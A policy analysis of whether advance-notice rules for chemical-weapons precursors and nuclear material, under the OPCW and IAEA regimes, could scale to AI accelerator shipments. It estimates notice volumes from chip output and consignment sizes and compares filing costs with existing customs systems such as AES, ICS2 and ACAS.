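# Whether Advance Notice of Every Shipment Can Scale from Chemical Agents and Nuclear Material to AI Chips

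## How advance notice works for chemical agents and nuclear material

Advance notice of shipment lets an authority learn about dangerous goods before they move. The sender, the recipient or their governments report what will move, how much, from whom, to whom and when. Two international regimes have used it for decades. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, give notice before they send each other nerve agents and a few similar chemicals. Countries with nuclear safeguards agreements give notice of their larger shipments of plutonium and uranium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons.

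Some proposals for governing AI would extend advance notice to accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models. The obvious difficulty is volume. Governments declared 10 and 29 transfers of the most dangerous chemicals in the two most recent years on record, while accelerators ship by the million in ordinary freight. How much that difference matters depends on the purpose of the notice, and the chemical and nuclear procedures are the best guide to that purpose.

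### Notices, licences and reports

An exporter who has given advance notice can generally ship on the planned day if the authority does not reply, whereas one who has applied for a licence must wait until it is granted. A report after the fact arrives once the goods have gone, so the authority can only ask questions about them. In grouped reporting, one such report covers many shipments for a given period, customer or site.

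The same shipment may need advance notice, an annual report and a licence. In the United States, companies that trade in the Chemical Weapons Convention's most tightly controlled chemicals must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, before every export and import. They must also report to BIS annually and still obtain any licence the shipment requires. In Britain, anyone who wants to produce, possess or use certain very toxic chemicals needs a licence, and officials separately collect information on chemical activities from about 350 organisations each year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

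Under the definition in BIS's *15 C.F.R. Part 710* (2006), the bureau answers a company's advance notice with a letter giving the earliest date for the shipment. Waiting for that letter may feel to the company much like waiting for a licence, but the licensing process, not the letter, determines whether the sale should happen at all.

Each notice covers a consignment, meaning the goods that travel together from one sender to one recipient under one set of transport documents. A consignment may hold a single vial or several thousand chips. A leg is one cross-border movement in a product's journey. A product that crosses three borders between the first factory and the final customer makes three legs, so a rule requiring notice of every shipment applies three times.

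### One Schedule 1 transfer

Schedule 1 is the strictest of the Convention's three lists of chemicals and includes nerve and blister agents. Under Part VI of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a country may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and never more than one tonne in total. It may send them only to another party to the Convention, for those same purposes. The recipient may not pass them on to a third country, so a Schedule 1 chemical is usually transferred between countries only once.

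Suppose an American company plans to send ten milligrams of sarin, a nerve agent, to a British laboratory on 1 June to test gas-mask filters. The company must notify BIS at least 45 days ahead, by 17 April. The American and British governments must then each notify the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, at least 30 days ahead, by 2 May. The company files with BIS because the treaty makes governments responsible for notifying the OPCW. The 15 days between the deadlines give the American government time to check the company's notice and pass it on.

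Part VI requires both countries to notify the Secretariat "of the transfer" but doesn't list what the notice must contain. Presumably each notice has to identify the transfer well enough for staff in The Hague to match it with the other country's. The details go in the annual declaration, which each government must file within 90 days of the end of the year, so by about 31 March. The declaration gives the chemical's name, structural formula and registry number (a standard identifier, where one exists), along with the quantity, recipient and purpose of each transfer. The OPCW therefore receives four records of the ten milligrams of sarin, two notices in the spring and two declarations the following year.

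Some governments file their declarations late. Of the 102 countries that declared their past activities in 2024, 76 met the deadline, according to the OPCW's report on the Convention's implementation that year (OPCW, 2025). These declarations cover far more than Schedule 1, so the countries that send nerve agents are not necessarily among the late filers. But if the OPCW relied on annual reports alone, it might have to wait past the deadline for some of its information.

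The 30-day wait has one exception, for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1 that also has medical and diagnostic uses. When five milligrams or less is sent for those uses, the two governments need only notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the consolidated official text, dates this change to 31 October 1999, about two and a half years after the treaty took effect. American companies still had to notify BIS in advance, but under the 2006 definition they owed three days' notice instead of 45. Even in a trade this small, a month's delay was awkward enough for one routine product that the parties changed the treaty to remove it.

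Part VI gives the OPCW's Secretariat 30 days' notice of a transfer but no power to refuse it, and no specific right to open the parcel before it leaves or when it arrives. The OPCW inspects facilities instead. At the end of 2024, countries had declared 28 Schedule 1 facilities, and the OPCW inspected 11 of them that year. Inspectors can compare a facility's stock with the declared quantities, and the transfer notices help explain why the stock has grown or shrunk. The notices are also relevant to each country's one-tonne limit, because chemicals received from abroad count towards it.

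The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* exempts laboratories from the facility declarations and inspections if they synthesise less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. The transfer rule has no such lower limit, apart from the shorter notice for saxitoxin. The OPCW may therefore learn about a small consignment to an exempt laboratory only from the notices and the annual declarations.

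Countries report very few Schedule 1 transfers to the OPCW. For 2023, 17 countries declared 29 transfers. Both sides had notified and declared 28 of them, and only the receiving country had done so for the other. For 2022, the OPCW (2024) recorded ten transfers, declared by five countries, and again one case in which only the receiving country had reported. Transfers nearly tripled from 2022 to 2023, but the 2023 transfers still produced only 57 notices, or about one a week. The OPCW should publish figures for 2024 around the end of November 2026, since it dated its last two annual reports 28 November 2024 and 27 November 2025.

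Agreement on 37 of 39 transfers over two years is a good result, and much better than the OPCW gets for the less dangerous chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3, where the two sides' annual figures often disagree. It shows that governments which intend to comply can follow the procedure almost without error at this volume. But the count includes only transfers that countries declare, so it would miss a consignment of sarin that both governments kept quiet about, and it does not measure how many transfers go unreported.

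### One nuclear shipment

Nuclear notices cover more shipments than chemical notices do, and their rules are more detailed. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* is the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. Countries without nuclear weapons conclude these agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agreements cover all their peaceful nuclear material. Paragraphs 91 to 97 of the model deal with international transfers.

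The duty to give notice applies above one effective kilogram, a unit that weights material by its usefulness for a weapon. For plutonium, effective kilograms equal the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, they equal the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, which is the share of the uranium that consists of the isotopes uranium-235 and uranium-233. Thorium and less enriched uranium have small fixed multipliers. The table shows what this means for some common materials.

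| Material | Effective kilograms per kilogram | Weight that makes one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 0.81 | 1.2 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 0.04 | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 0.0025 | 400 kg |
| Natural uranium | 0.0001 | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% or less) and thorium | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |

Exporters could avoid a threshold like this by splitting their shipments, so the drafters added a rule to prevent it. If several shipments to the same country within three months are each below one effective kilogram but together exceed it, the exporting country must give notice of them too. For example, three 200-kilogram shipments of uranium enriched to 5% total 1.5 effective kilograms. US export controls have a loosely similar measure for accelerators, called total processing performance (TPP). It measures a chip's computing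 power, and officials can add it up across a shipment.

Suppose a fuel plant in South Korea sells 20 tonnes of uranium, enriched to 4%, to a power station in the United Arab Emirates. That is 32 effective kilograms, well above the threshold. The plant plans to start preparing the fuel for transport on 1 September. Once the parties have settled the contract, the South Korean government must notify the IAEA, normally at least two weeks before preparation starts, so by 18 August. The IAEA and a country may agree on different procedures. The notice identifies the material and, if possible, gives its expected quantity and composition. It names the accounting area in the plant that the material will leave, the destination country, and the dates and places of preparation for shipping. It also gives the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival, and the point at which the Emirates will take responsibility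 for the material.

The notice period is counted back from the packing date so that inspectors can check the material before it is packed. The IAEA (2016) explains in its *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Provision of Information to the IAEA* that it may want to verify the quantity, take samples or seal the containers. Inspectors can count and measure the fuel while it is still in the plant, but once workers have closed the transport containers, the same check requires reopening them. If an inspector watches the packing and seals the containers, an intact seal on arrival is good evidence that the contents have not changed on the way.

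Under the IAEA model agreement, nothing the agency does or plans in response to a notice may delay the transfer. If no inspector can reach the plant by 1 September, packing goes ahead unobserved. The IAEA therefore has only the two weeks to arrange a check, and if the notice arrives late, it loses that chance while the sale still goes ahead.

The IAEA has a second opportunity to inspect the fuel when it arrives. The Emirates must notify the IAEA of the import as far in advance as possible, and no later than the day they assume responsibility for the fuel. Their notice again identifies the material and adds the expected arrival date, the place of delivery and the date the recipient intends to unpack it. Inspectors can then examine the fuel as it is unpacked, though here too they may not delay the work. If an unusual incident, including a significant delay in transit, leads either government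 to believe that material is or may be missing, that government must send the IAEA a special report.

Responsibility passes directly from exporter to importer at a point the two governments agree on, no later than arrival. A country does not become responsible merely because the fuel crosses its territory or travels on a ship under its flag. So a freighter that stops at two other ports on the way to the Gulf requires no further notices. But if a sale sends the uranium first to one country for processing and then to another, each leg requires a new pair of notices.

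Governments set their own deadlines to fit the international ones, as BIS does for chemicals. *Circumstances requiring advance notification*, a rule in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires American firms covered by the country's safeguards agreements to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in writing even of shipments that already have an export licence. The NRC's *Timing of advance notification* requires this notice at least 20 days before the firm prepares the material for shipment and, for imports, at least 12 days before unpacking. The commission can approve a shorter period for a particular shipment. The firm's export deadline is therefore six days earlier than the normal international one, compared with 15 days earlier for chemicals.

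Some countries issue general licences, which cover a large quantity of material over a long period, so a single licence can cover many shipments. The IAEA calls it essential that the national safeguards authority still receive timely information about each export under such a licence, and suggests that licence conditions can require the firm to provide a copy of the customs declaration.

When nuclear material goes to a country where the IAEA will not apply safeguards to it, the exporting country must arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer to the IAEA within three months of accepting responsibility for the material. Nuclear-weapon states, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige to accept comprehensive safeguards, have voluntarily filled part of the gap in reporting. In letters that the IAEA published as *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material*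 (1974), the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to giving the IAEA information on their nuclear exports and imports.

### Counting nuclear notices

The number of nuclear shipments a year depends heavily on what one counts. It is often said to be in the thousands, which may be right, but the IAEA's guide to reporting gives no total of advance notices that would settle the question. The guide distinguishes these notices from accounting reports, in which countries record every change in their stocks of nuclear material.

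The Korean sale could produce far more accounting entries than advance notices. If the 20 tonnes travel as one consignment of 50 fuel assemblies, the sale produces two advance notices, one from each government. Accounting works by batch, a portion of material that the plant handles as a unit. If the plant treats each assembly as a batch, South Korea records 50 shipments and the Emirates record 50 receipts, for a total of 100 accounting entries.

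Accounting also covers much smaller amounts than advance notice does. The IAEA asks governments about any shipment of more than 16 grams of plutonium that lacks a matching receipt, whereas advance notice is compulsory only above a kilogram. For uranium enriched to 5%, the query level is 150 grams of fissile content, or about three kilograms of uranium, compared with 400 kilograms for advance notice. Even transactions below the query levels must appear in both countries' accounts. Early-stage material, such as uranium concentrate that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment, needs only an annual summary of imports and exports, with no advance notice.

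"Thousands" is therefore best treated as an unconfirmed figure that fits the accounting entries more easily than the notices. Anyone citing it as proof that advance notice already works at that scale would first need to show that it counts notices.

### The four jobs of a notice

Advance notice can be useful for several reasons, and a scheme for chips might provide some of these benefits without the others. The most demanding is the chance to inspect goods before they leave or as they arrive, which requires inspectors to know the place and date in time to travel there. The nuclear rules exist largely for this purpose, which is why the notice must name the packing site and the unpacking day. The chemical rules serve it only indirectly, through inspections of the facilities where the chemicals end up. In both regimes, the benefit depends on having inspectors with time to act on the notice.

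Matching means checking whether the sender's and recipient's reports of a transfer agree. It needs two independent reports and a way to pair them, and it can reveal both honest mistakes and a sender who ships more than the recipient admits to receiving. The OPCW found the one-sided transfers of 2022 and 2023 this way. But neither report has to arrive early. The IAEA does much of its matching with accounting entries that governments file after the transfer, and it regularly sends them lists of shipments without receipts and receipts without shipments.

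A duty to give notice also makes an unannounced shipment a breach in itself. If a customs officer finds ten milligrams of sarin in a parcel and no notice is on file, nobody has to prove what the recipient meant to do with it or wait until the following March to see whether the sender declares it. This makes a breach much easier to prove, because intent is the hardest thing to demonstrate about goods with both peaceful and military uses. However, the duty to notify does not help anyone find the parcel.

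Finding the omission may not be enough to resolve it quickly either. The OPCW's long dispute with Syria is an example, although it concerned declarations of weapons and facilities rather than transfer notices. Between 2014 and the end of 2024, the OPCW raised 26 outstanding issues about gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declarations and resolved seven of them.

Finally, an advance notice leaves a record. Years later, an investigator can use it to establish who claimed to be sending what to whom, and compare that with a stock found in the wrong place. An annual declaration also leaves a record, often a fuller one, but the declarant writes it already knowing how the shipment went. The sender of an advance notice commits to a quantity, a recipient and a date before anything has gone wrong, and must explain any departure from them. The IAEA relies on this commitment when a planned export does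 not take place. If the government has not reported the cancellation, the agency will probably write to ask why the expected change in the country's stocks never appeared.

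## How many notices AI chip shipments would generate

One notice covers a whole consignment, so the number of notices for accelerators would depend more on how sellers group chips for shipping than on how many chips they make. Ten racks of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's main AI product in 2025 and the first half of 2026, hold 720 accelerators and could cross a border under a single notice. If 720 accelerators were instead sold in eight-chip servers, with two servers going to each customer, they would need 45 notices.

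### Dies, packages and racks

A processor starts as a die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The finished component is a package, which holds one or more dies and, in most accelerators, several stacks of fast memory. Companies do not always make clear whether they mean the die or the package when they say "GPU".

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Blackwell shipments at 6 million units over four quarters, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025). Huang was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute estimates chip sales, therefore treats the figure as 3 million packages. The table converts this output into other units, assuming in each case that all of it went into that form.

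| Unit | Blackwell output to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Dies | 6 million |
| Packages | 3 million |
| Boards with two packages | 1.5 million |
| Servers with eight packages | 375,000 |
| Racks with 72 packages | about 42,000 |
| Consignments of ten racks | about 4,200 |

According to Epoch AI, most of the output went into 72-package racks. If all those racks had been shipped ten at a time, the 6 million units in Huang's statement would have needed only about 4,200 notices for each border they crossed.

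Huang also expected Nvidia to ship 20 million units of the new generation, compared with 4 million of the previous one, Hopper. If the 20 million units are again dies, they make up 10 million packages, because each new package has two main dies. A Hopper package has only one, so the number of packages would grow from 4 million to 10 million rather than fivefold.

Confusion over units could also prevent notices from matching. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that Nvidia planned to count each die as a GPU, starting with its next generation, Rubin, and to name a rack with 72 packages "NVL144". A sender could then declare 144 GPUs and the recipient 72 for the same rack. Both would be accurate, but an official would have to investigate the discrepancy. Jon Peddie Research also gives 144 as the number of GPUs in Kyber, a denser rack that Nvidia plans for 2027, so the same number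 could describe two different machines. Notices should state the number of packages, because a package is a single physical object and the smallest item that works as an accelerator.

### Annual output

No company or government publishes a full count of accelerators. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates deliveries from revenue, reported prices and the few volumes that companies disclose. In its January 2026 quarterly table, the first nine months of 2025 add up to 7.7 million packages. That total is too high because, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the institute cut its estimate for Trainium2, Amazon's own accelerator, from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed a figure.

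With the correction, the total for the nine months is about 7 million packages. Nvidia accounts for 3.3 million of them, Google's TPUs for 2.1 million, Amazon for 0.8 million, Huawei for 0.6 million and AMD for 0.3 million. If the fourth quarter matched the average of the other three, output for 2025 was about 9.4 million. This figure is rough because most of the institute's 90% confidence intervals for individual chips and quarters span a factor of about two, and the table omits smaller designers such as China's Cambricon.

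Some of these chips need no notice of an international shipment because Huawei sells them inside China. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000, perhaps because it covers only chips that Huawei can make without foreign parts. Subtracting the 800,000 leaves about 8.6 million packages.

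Full figures for 2026 are not yet available, but the number of packages need not grow as fast as the computing power they provide. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, the Hopper chip Epoch uses as its unit of comparison. Epoch's January table lists about 780,000 TPUs for the same quarter of 2025, with the power of 800,000 H100s. On these figures, the computing power shipped was 2.5 times as high as a year earlier, while the number of packages barely changed. The comparison is loose because Epoch may have revised its 2025 estimates and Broadcom's shipments vary a good deal between quarters. Nvidia's unit numbers probably did rise, because Huang's forecast left about 7 million packages to ship after October 2025.

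### From the wafer to the data center

Nearly all leading accelerators begin at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC prints the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, mostly in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory and ship it to TSMC (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*). TSMC then attaches the dies and memory stacks to a common base, a process called CoWoS packaging (Epoch AI, *FAQ* on chip components). The finished accelerator still needs a board, power and cooling before anyone can use it.

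Three Taiwanese companies, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build most AI servers, and Tom's Hardware reports that they are expanding their plants in the United States and Mexico. A finished accelerator that is installed in a server in Taiwan and then shipped to a data center in Texas crosses one border. If a plant in Mexico builds the server, the accelerator crosses two, from Taiwan to Mexico and then from Mexico to Texas.

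The United States imported $53.5 billion of servers from Taiwan and almost as much, $46.9 billion, from Mexico in the first seven months of 2026, with Vietnam third, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026). Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* cites a bank's report that Mexico led in the second quarter. These totals include servers without accelerators, so they are only a rough guide to where the chips go. Most of the parts in Mexican servers come from abroad, however, and Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* names Taiwan as a top supplier. It is reasonable to assume that close to half of the chips bound for American data centers cross two borders, first into Mexico and then into the United States.

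Sales to small buyers may add a third shipment. A university in Chile, for example, might order two servers from a distributor in Miami, which bought them from a plant in Mexico, which bought the chips from Taiwan. Large buyers are more likely to take delivery directly from the server plant, but their number is growing. Broadcom now delivers the same TPU to Google and Anthropic and has begun shipping a chip designed for OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Deliveries to two recipients need two notices even if they leave the factory on the same day.

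The drafters of a rule would have to decide where along this route the duty to give notice begins. One argument for starting early, with the logic die, is that Huawei relied on TSMC for the logic dies in its accelerators until the United States tightened its controls (You et al.). A rule that covered only finished accelerators would have missed those shipments. However, a die has no memory and does nothing by itself, and some dies will fail before they become accelerators. One package may also contain several dies, so the quantities reported before and after packaging would not match.

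The packaged chip is a better starting point for notices. It has a definite computing power, which officials can express in TPP, and after packaging, the number of units stays the same unless a chip breaks. Governments that worry about dies and memory can control them through licences, as the United States and several of its allies already do.

The duty to give notice must then apply to any machine that contains the chip. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that US imports under the customs code for GPUs were far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. A likely explanation is that many GPUs enter the country inside servers, which importers declare under a different code. A rule that applied only to goods declared as GPUs would miss those chips.

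### A worked count

The annual number of notices comes from a short formula:

notices per year = sum over all legs of (units shipped ÷ units per consignment) + amendments

Suppose 6 million chips cross one border in a year, with one notice per consignment. If 90% of them travel in consignments of ten racks, or 720 chips, they generate 5,400,000 ÷ 720 = 7,500 notices. If the other 10% travel in consignments of two eight-chip servers, or 16 chips, they generate 600,000 ÷ 16 = 37,500 notices. The total is 45,000 notices, and five-sixths of them are for the smaller consignments, which carry a tenth of the chips.

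The number of notices has to be calculated separately for large and small consignments. Most chips in the example travel in large consignments, and the consignment size averaged over all chips is about 650. Dividing 6 million chips by 650 gives only about 9,200 notices, a fifth of the true number.

The table changes one input at a time. Only the number of chips and the sizes of servers and racks come from published sources. The share of chips in small orders and the number of racks that travel together are assumptions.

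| Change to the example | Notices for large consignments | Notices for small consignments | Total for one leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,500 | 37,500 | 45,000 |
| 8.6 million chips, as estimated for 2025 | 10,750 | 53,750 | 64,500 |
| Racks travel one at a time | 75,000 | 37,500 | 112,500 |
| Small orders carry 1% of chips | 8,250 | 3,750 | 12,000 |
| Small orders carry 20% of chips | 6,667 | 75,000 | 81,667 |
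| Small orders average 4 chips | 7,500 | 150,000 | 157,500 |
| Small orders average 64 chips | 7,500 | 9,375 | 16,875 |

Better estimates of how many chips TSMC makes would do little to narrow this range. The correction to the Trainium2 estimate removed 1.1 million chips, which would have needed about 1,500 notices if shipped in ten-rack consignments of 720, or almost 69,000 if shipped in consignments of 16. Information from freight companies and server makers about how they group their deliveries would do more to improve a forecast of the workload.

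Small orders can generate most of the notices even if they are a small part of the trade. If large consignments hold 720 chips and small ones hold 16, small orders produce half of all notices once they carry 2.2% of the chips. Larger racks would reduce the number of notices only slightly. If ten-rack consignments held 1,440 chips instead of 720, the total in the example would fall from 45,000 to 41,250.

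The exception is when racks travel singly, which could happen if a server plant sends out each rack as soon as it passes its tests. Large buyers would then produce two-thirds of the notices. The number of notices would depend heavily on how the rule treats several deliveries under one order, since each delivery with its own transport documents is a separate consignment.

A fuller estimate has to cover the whole route. If half of the 8.6 million chips cross a border on the way to a server plant, 1,000 at a time, they generate 4,300 notices. Shipping all 8.6 million to the country where they will be used, in the same mix of large and small consignments as before, generates another 64,500. If half of the chips in small orders then cross one more border from a distributor to the customer, still 16 at a time, they add about 26,900. The total for the three legs is roughly 96,000 notices. The estimate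 is probably too high for the second leg, because servers built in the United States for American data centers cross no border after assembly.

Exporters would also have to file amendments when plans change, for example when an airline cancels a flight or a customer takes eight racks instead of ten. Longer notice periods would produce more amendments, because more plans change in 30 days than in two. If a fifth of notices needed one amendment each, notices and amendments would total about 115,000. If sender and recipient both had to give notice, as the chemical and nuclear rules require, the total would double to about 230,000, or 630 a day.

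The full chip scheme would generate about 4,000 times as many notices as the 57 for Schedule 1 transfers in 2023. That gap is large but much smaller than the gap between a few dozen transfers and millions of chips. An official who reads every chemical notice and phones the sender about anything odd could not do the same for 630 chip notices a day.

### Where the small orders come from

The 16-chip order stands for a mixed group of shipments, and some of them do not appear in sales figures at all.

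Spares and warranty returns are probably the most important of these. They depend on how many chips are already in service, which far exceeds a year's sales. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppose 2% of them fail each year. Owners would send back 400,000 faulty chips and receive 400,000 replacements, for a total of 800,000 chip movements. At four chips per consignment, that makes 200,000 consignments, and if a quarter of them cross a border, they would need 50,000 notices. These rates are illustrative, but they show how repairs could generate more notices than all the new sales in the worked example. Operators could reduce the number by keeping spares on site and returning faulty chips in monthly batches. A long notice period would push them to do so, since a data center can hardly wait 30 days for a replacement part.

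The number of notices depends partly on whether the rule covers workstation cards, which go into individual desktop computers or small servers. The output figures above leave them out almost entirely. Epoch AI does not count gaming GPUs, though some AI developers use them, and it rounds sales of Nvidia's L40, a less powerful data-center card, down to zero. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At an assumed price of $10,000 per card, that is 200,000 to 300,000 cards, or roughly a quarter to a third of the number of H100s and H200s in the institute's table for that year. Resellers can ship such cards one at a time, so a performance threshold set slightly too low could add more notices than all the rack shipments combined.

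Resale will grow as chips age. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped nearly 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023. The A100 is now at least two generations old. The leading developers stop training their largest models on a chip about four years after its release, but the chip remains useful for other work. A data center that received its A100s in a few large deliveries may sell them to dozens of buyers in several countries, and some of those buyers may resell them. The manufacturer may not know about these sales, so the duty to give notice has to fall on whoever ships the chip, including small dealers who have never dealt with export rules.

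Loans produce shipments without a sale. A manufacturer may lend a server to a customer for testing, or take one to a trade fair abroad, and each loan needs a notice on the way out and another on the way back. Chips can also change owner, and the right to use them can change hands again, without a shipment or a notice. Nvidia's cloud division, for example, mostly uses computing power that Nvidia has sold to other companies and then rented back.

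Exempting small consignments would remove 37,500 of the 45,000 notices in the worked example, but it would also let a smuggler ship 16 chips at a time without ever filing a notice. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the median amount had all been H100s shipped in lots of 16, it would have taken about 41,000 consignments over several years, all below the threshold.

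## The cost of filing, and what customs systems already handle

In the estimate above, senders and recipients of accelerators would file about 230,000 notices and amendments a year. American exporters send their government that many export filings in five days. Ordinary trade already relies on electronic messages that describe goods before they move, and sending them costs much less than waiting. Filling in an American export form takes about $1.33 of a clerk's time, whereas holding a $3 million rack of accelerators for 30 days adds about $25,000 in capital costs.

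### American export filings

Companies exporting from the United States file Electronic Export Information through the Automated Export System (AES), which the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed together. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2026 Supporting Statement A 0607-0152* (2026), which justifies the system to the White House budget office, lists the contents of a filing:

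- a description of the goods and their commodity code
- quantity, weight and value
- the exporter, its agent, and the intermediate and final recipients
- the method of transport and the carrier
- the ports of export and unloading, the destination country and the export date.

This is nearly everything an advance notice needs. For accelerators, the main gap is that a filing for ten racks need not state how many chips they hold or how powerful those chips are.

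The exporter or a freight agent enters the data, and software checks it for invalid or impossible entries. Only a filing that passes gets a reference number, which the exporter gives to the carrier. Without one, a carrier such as FedEx or UPS is unlikely to take the goods, according to Simplified Trade Solutions, which advises exporters. A chip scheme could copy this arrangement so that every freight company would check that a notice exists without having to understand accelerators.

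The required notice is short. Exporters must have the number at least two hours before a plane's scheduled departure, one hour before a truck reaches the border and two hours before a train does. For ships, the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile sets the deadline at 24 hours before loading. Some approved exporters may file after departure, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Timeframes for submitting your Electronic Export Information* (2011).

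AES receives 16,768,118 filings a year. The U.S. Census Bureau estimates that each takes three minutes on average, including record-keeping, and values the time at $26.64 an hour, the mean wage of cargo and freight agents. That comes to $22.3 million a year for all exporters. The government's export statistics programme costs another $7.7 million, or about 46 cents per filing. The Census Bureau earlier said that the paper form AES replaced took 11 minutes.

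In 2025 an anonymous commenter disputed the bureau's three-minute estimate, citing a survey in which users of the free filing website averaged ten minutes. The bureau replied that its figure covers a wider range of filings, many of which reuse saved templates or draw on company databases, and that 87% of filings have no more than two lines of goods. Both figures could be right for different filers. Nvidia's freight agents probably take about as long as the bureau's average, while a dealer who sells two used servers a year will type everything in by hand.

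Whether a filing takes three minutes or ten hardly matters for chips. At three minutes each, 230,000 filings would cost about $306,000 a year, and at ten minutes about $1 million. A chip notice might well take longer, since someone would have to add serial numbers and look into the customer. But even if each took an hour of a compliance specialist's time at $100, the total would be $23 million, or less than $3 for each of the 8.6 million chips estimated for 2025.

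Small sellers might not have to learn the system. In 2024, 19,978 filers submitted the American data on behalf of 278,207 exporters. Filing is even more concentrated in Britain. The British government's *Customs declarants and declaration volumes for international trade in 2025* (2026) counts 91.3 million declarations from 4,880 declarants. A dealer could likewise pay a freight agent to file a chip notice, but the agent would know only what the dealer chose to disclose.

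The Census Bureau reports an error rate below 0.2% in AES records, which mainly shows that the automatic checks work. These checks can reject a nonexistent port or a missing quantity, but they will accept a false recipient with a plausible name and a real address.

Most US exports to Canada need no filing, because the two countries exchange import data and each uses the other's imports as its own export record. This saves American exporters more than 12 million filings a year. The arrangement works for trade statistics, but it leaves only one record of each transfer, and matching needs two independent ones. The United States still requires filings for licence-controlled goods going to Canada, so it keeps the second record for its most sensitive exports.

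### Filings before goods enter

Importing authorities also collect data in advance, mainly to find bombs, drugs and other dangerous cargo. In the European Union, carriers and freight forwarders send an Entry Summary Declaration to a shared system called Import Control System 2 (ICS2). For each item, the declaration includes a full description, a six-digit commodity code, the companies involved, a trader registration number and shipping details, according to AEB's *What is ICS2?*. The declaration is due at least one hour before arrival for road freight and two hours for rail, according to Customs Declarations UK. For air freight, a smaller set of data is due before the cargo is loaded.

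According to the European Commission's *Import Control System 2*, customs authorities then analyse the declaration for risk and may ask for more information, require the carrier to screen the cargo, or forbid loading. The analysis resumes only once the filer has answered. When the goods arrive, the carrier must present them to customs. The Commission also publishes a list of "stop words", terms too vague to describe goods. A chip rule would need a similar list that includes "computer parts".

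Several companies can each file the part of the declaration they know. A forwarder may know the buyer while the airline knows the flight, and neither has to reveal everything to the other. That would suit shipments of accelerators, because the manufacturer, server builder and carrier know different facts about the same shipment.

The Commission's list of the system's successes in 2025 includes a suspected scheme to evade alcohol duty in Denmark, which came to light because a declaration was missing. It also includes nearly two tonnes of cannabis and more than 360 kilograms of cocaine seized at Luxembourg airport. These cases show that advance data help customs officers find things, but the list doesn't measure how much got through.

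Connecting companies to ICS2 was harder than getting them to file. The EU started with air post and express parcels in March 2021. It promised traders a single access point in place of 27 national interfaces (EEAS, *Safety and security changes in the transportation of goods*). Road and rail carriers were due to join by September 2025, but by the middle of that year many companies were struggling to register for a connection, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission extended the deadline to the end of December for eight member states and Northern Ireland. All member states were using the system by then, almost five years after the first release.

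A chip scheme would involve far fewer companies, but it would face a similar problem if every government built its own portal. It would also have to define what counts as one shipment. BIFA (2026), the British freight forwarders' association, reports that traders are unsure how to declare several consignments that travel together under a single ICS2 declaration.

The United States has its own rule for incoming air freight, called Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS). In October 2010, terrorists hid explosives in two shipments of printers addressed to Chicago. At the time, an airline could send its cargo data after the plane had taken off. ACAS began as a voluntary pilot in December 2010 and became mandatory in 2018. Filers must now send the data as early as practicable, and before the cargo is loaded.

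The 2018 rule required six items in every filing: the shipper, the recipient, a description of the cargo, the quantity, the weight and the air waybill number. Software reviews every filing. An officer then reads the ones it flags and decides whether to request information, order extra screening or keep the cargo off the plane. Each filer must provide a phone number and email address that someone monitors day and night.

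After incendiary devices caused fires at European cargo facilities in July 2024, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) expanded the list of required data. Its *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025) adds details about the customer's account and, for some online purchases, a link to the product and the internet address of the device used to buy it. CBP expects the additions to cost between $117 million and $119 million a year, five times the value of all the time exporters spend on AES filings. The totals can't be used to compare the cost per filing, because ACAS covers a huge number of online shopping parcels and the estimate includes costs to CBP as well as to companies. But they do suggest that filing becomes expensive when it requires information the filer doesn't already have. An airline already has a parcel's weight, but it must get the buyer's internet address from a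 shop that may never have stored it.

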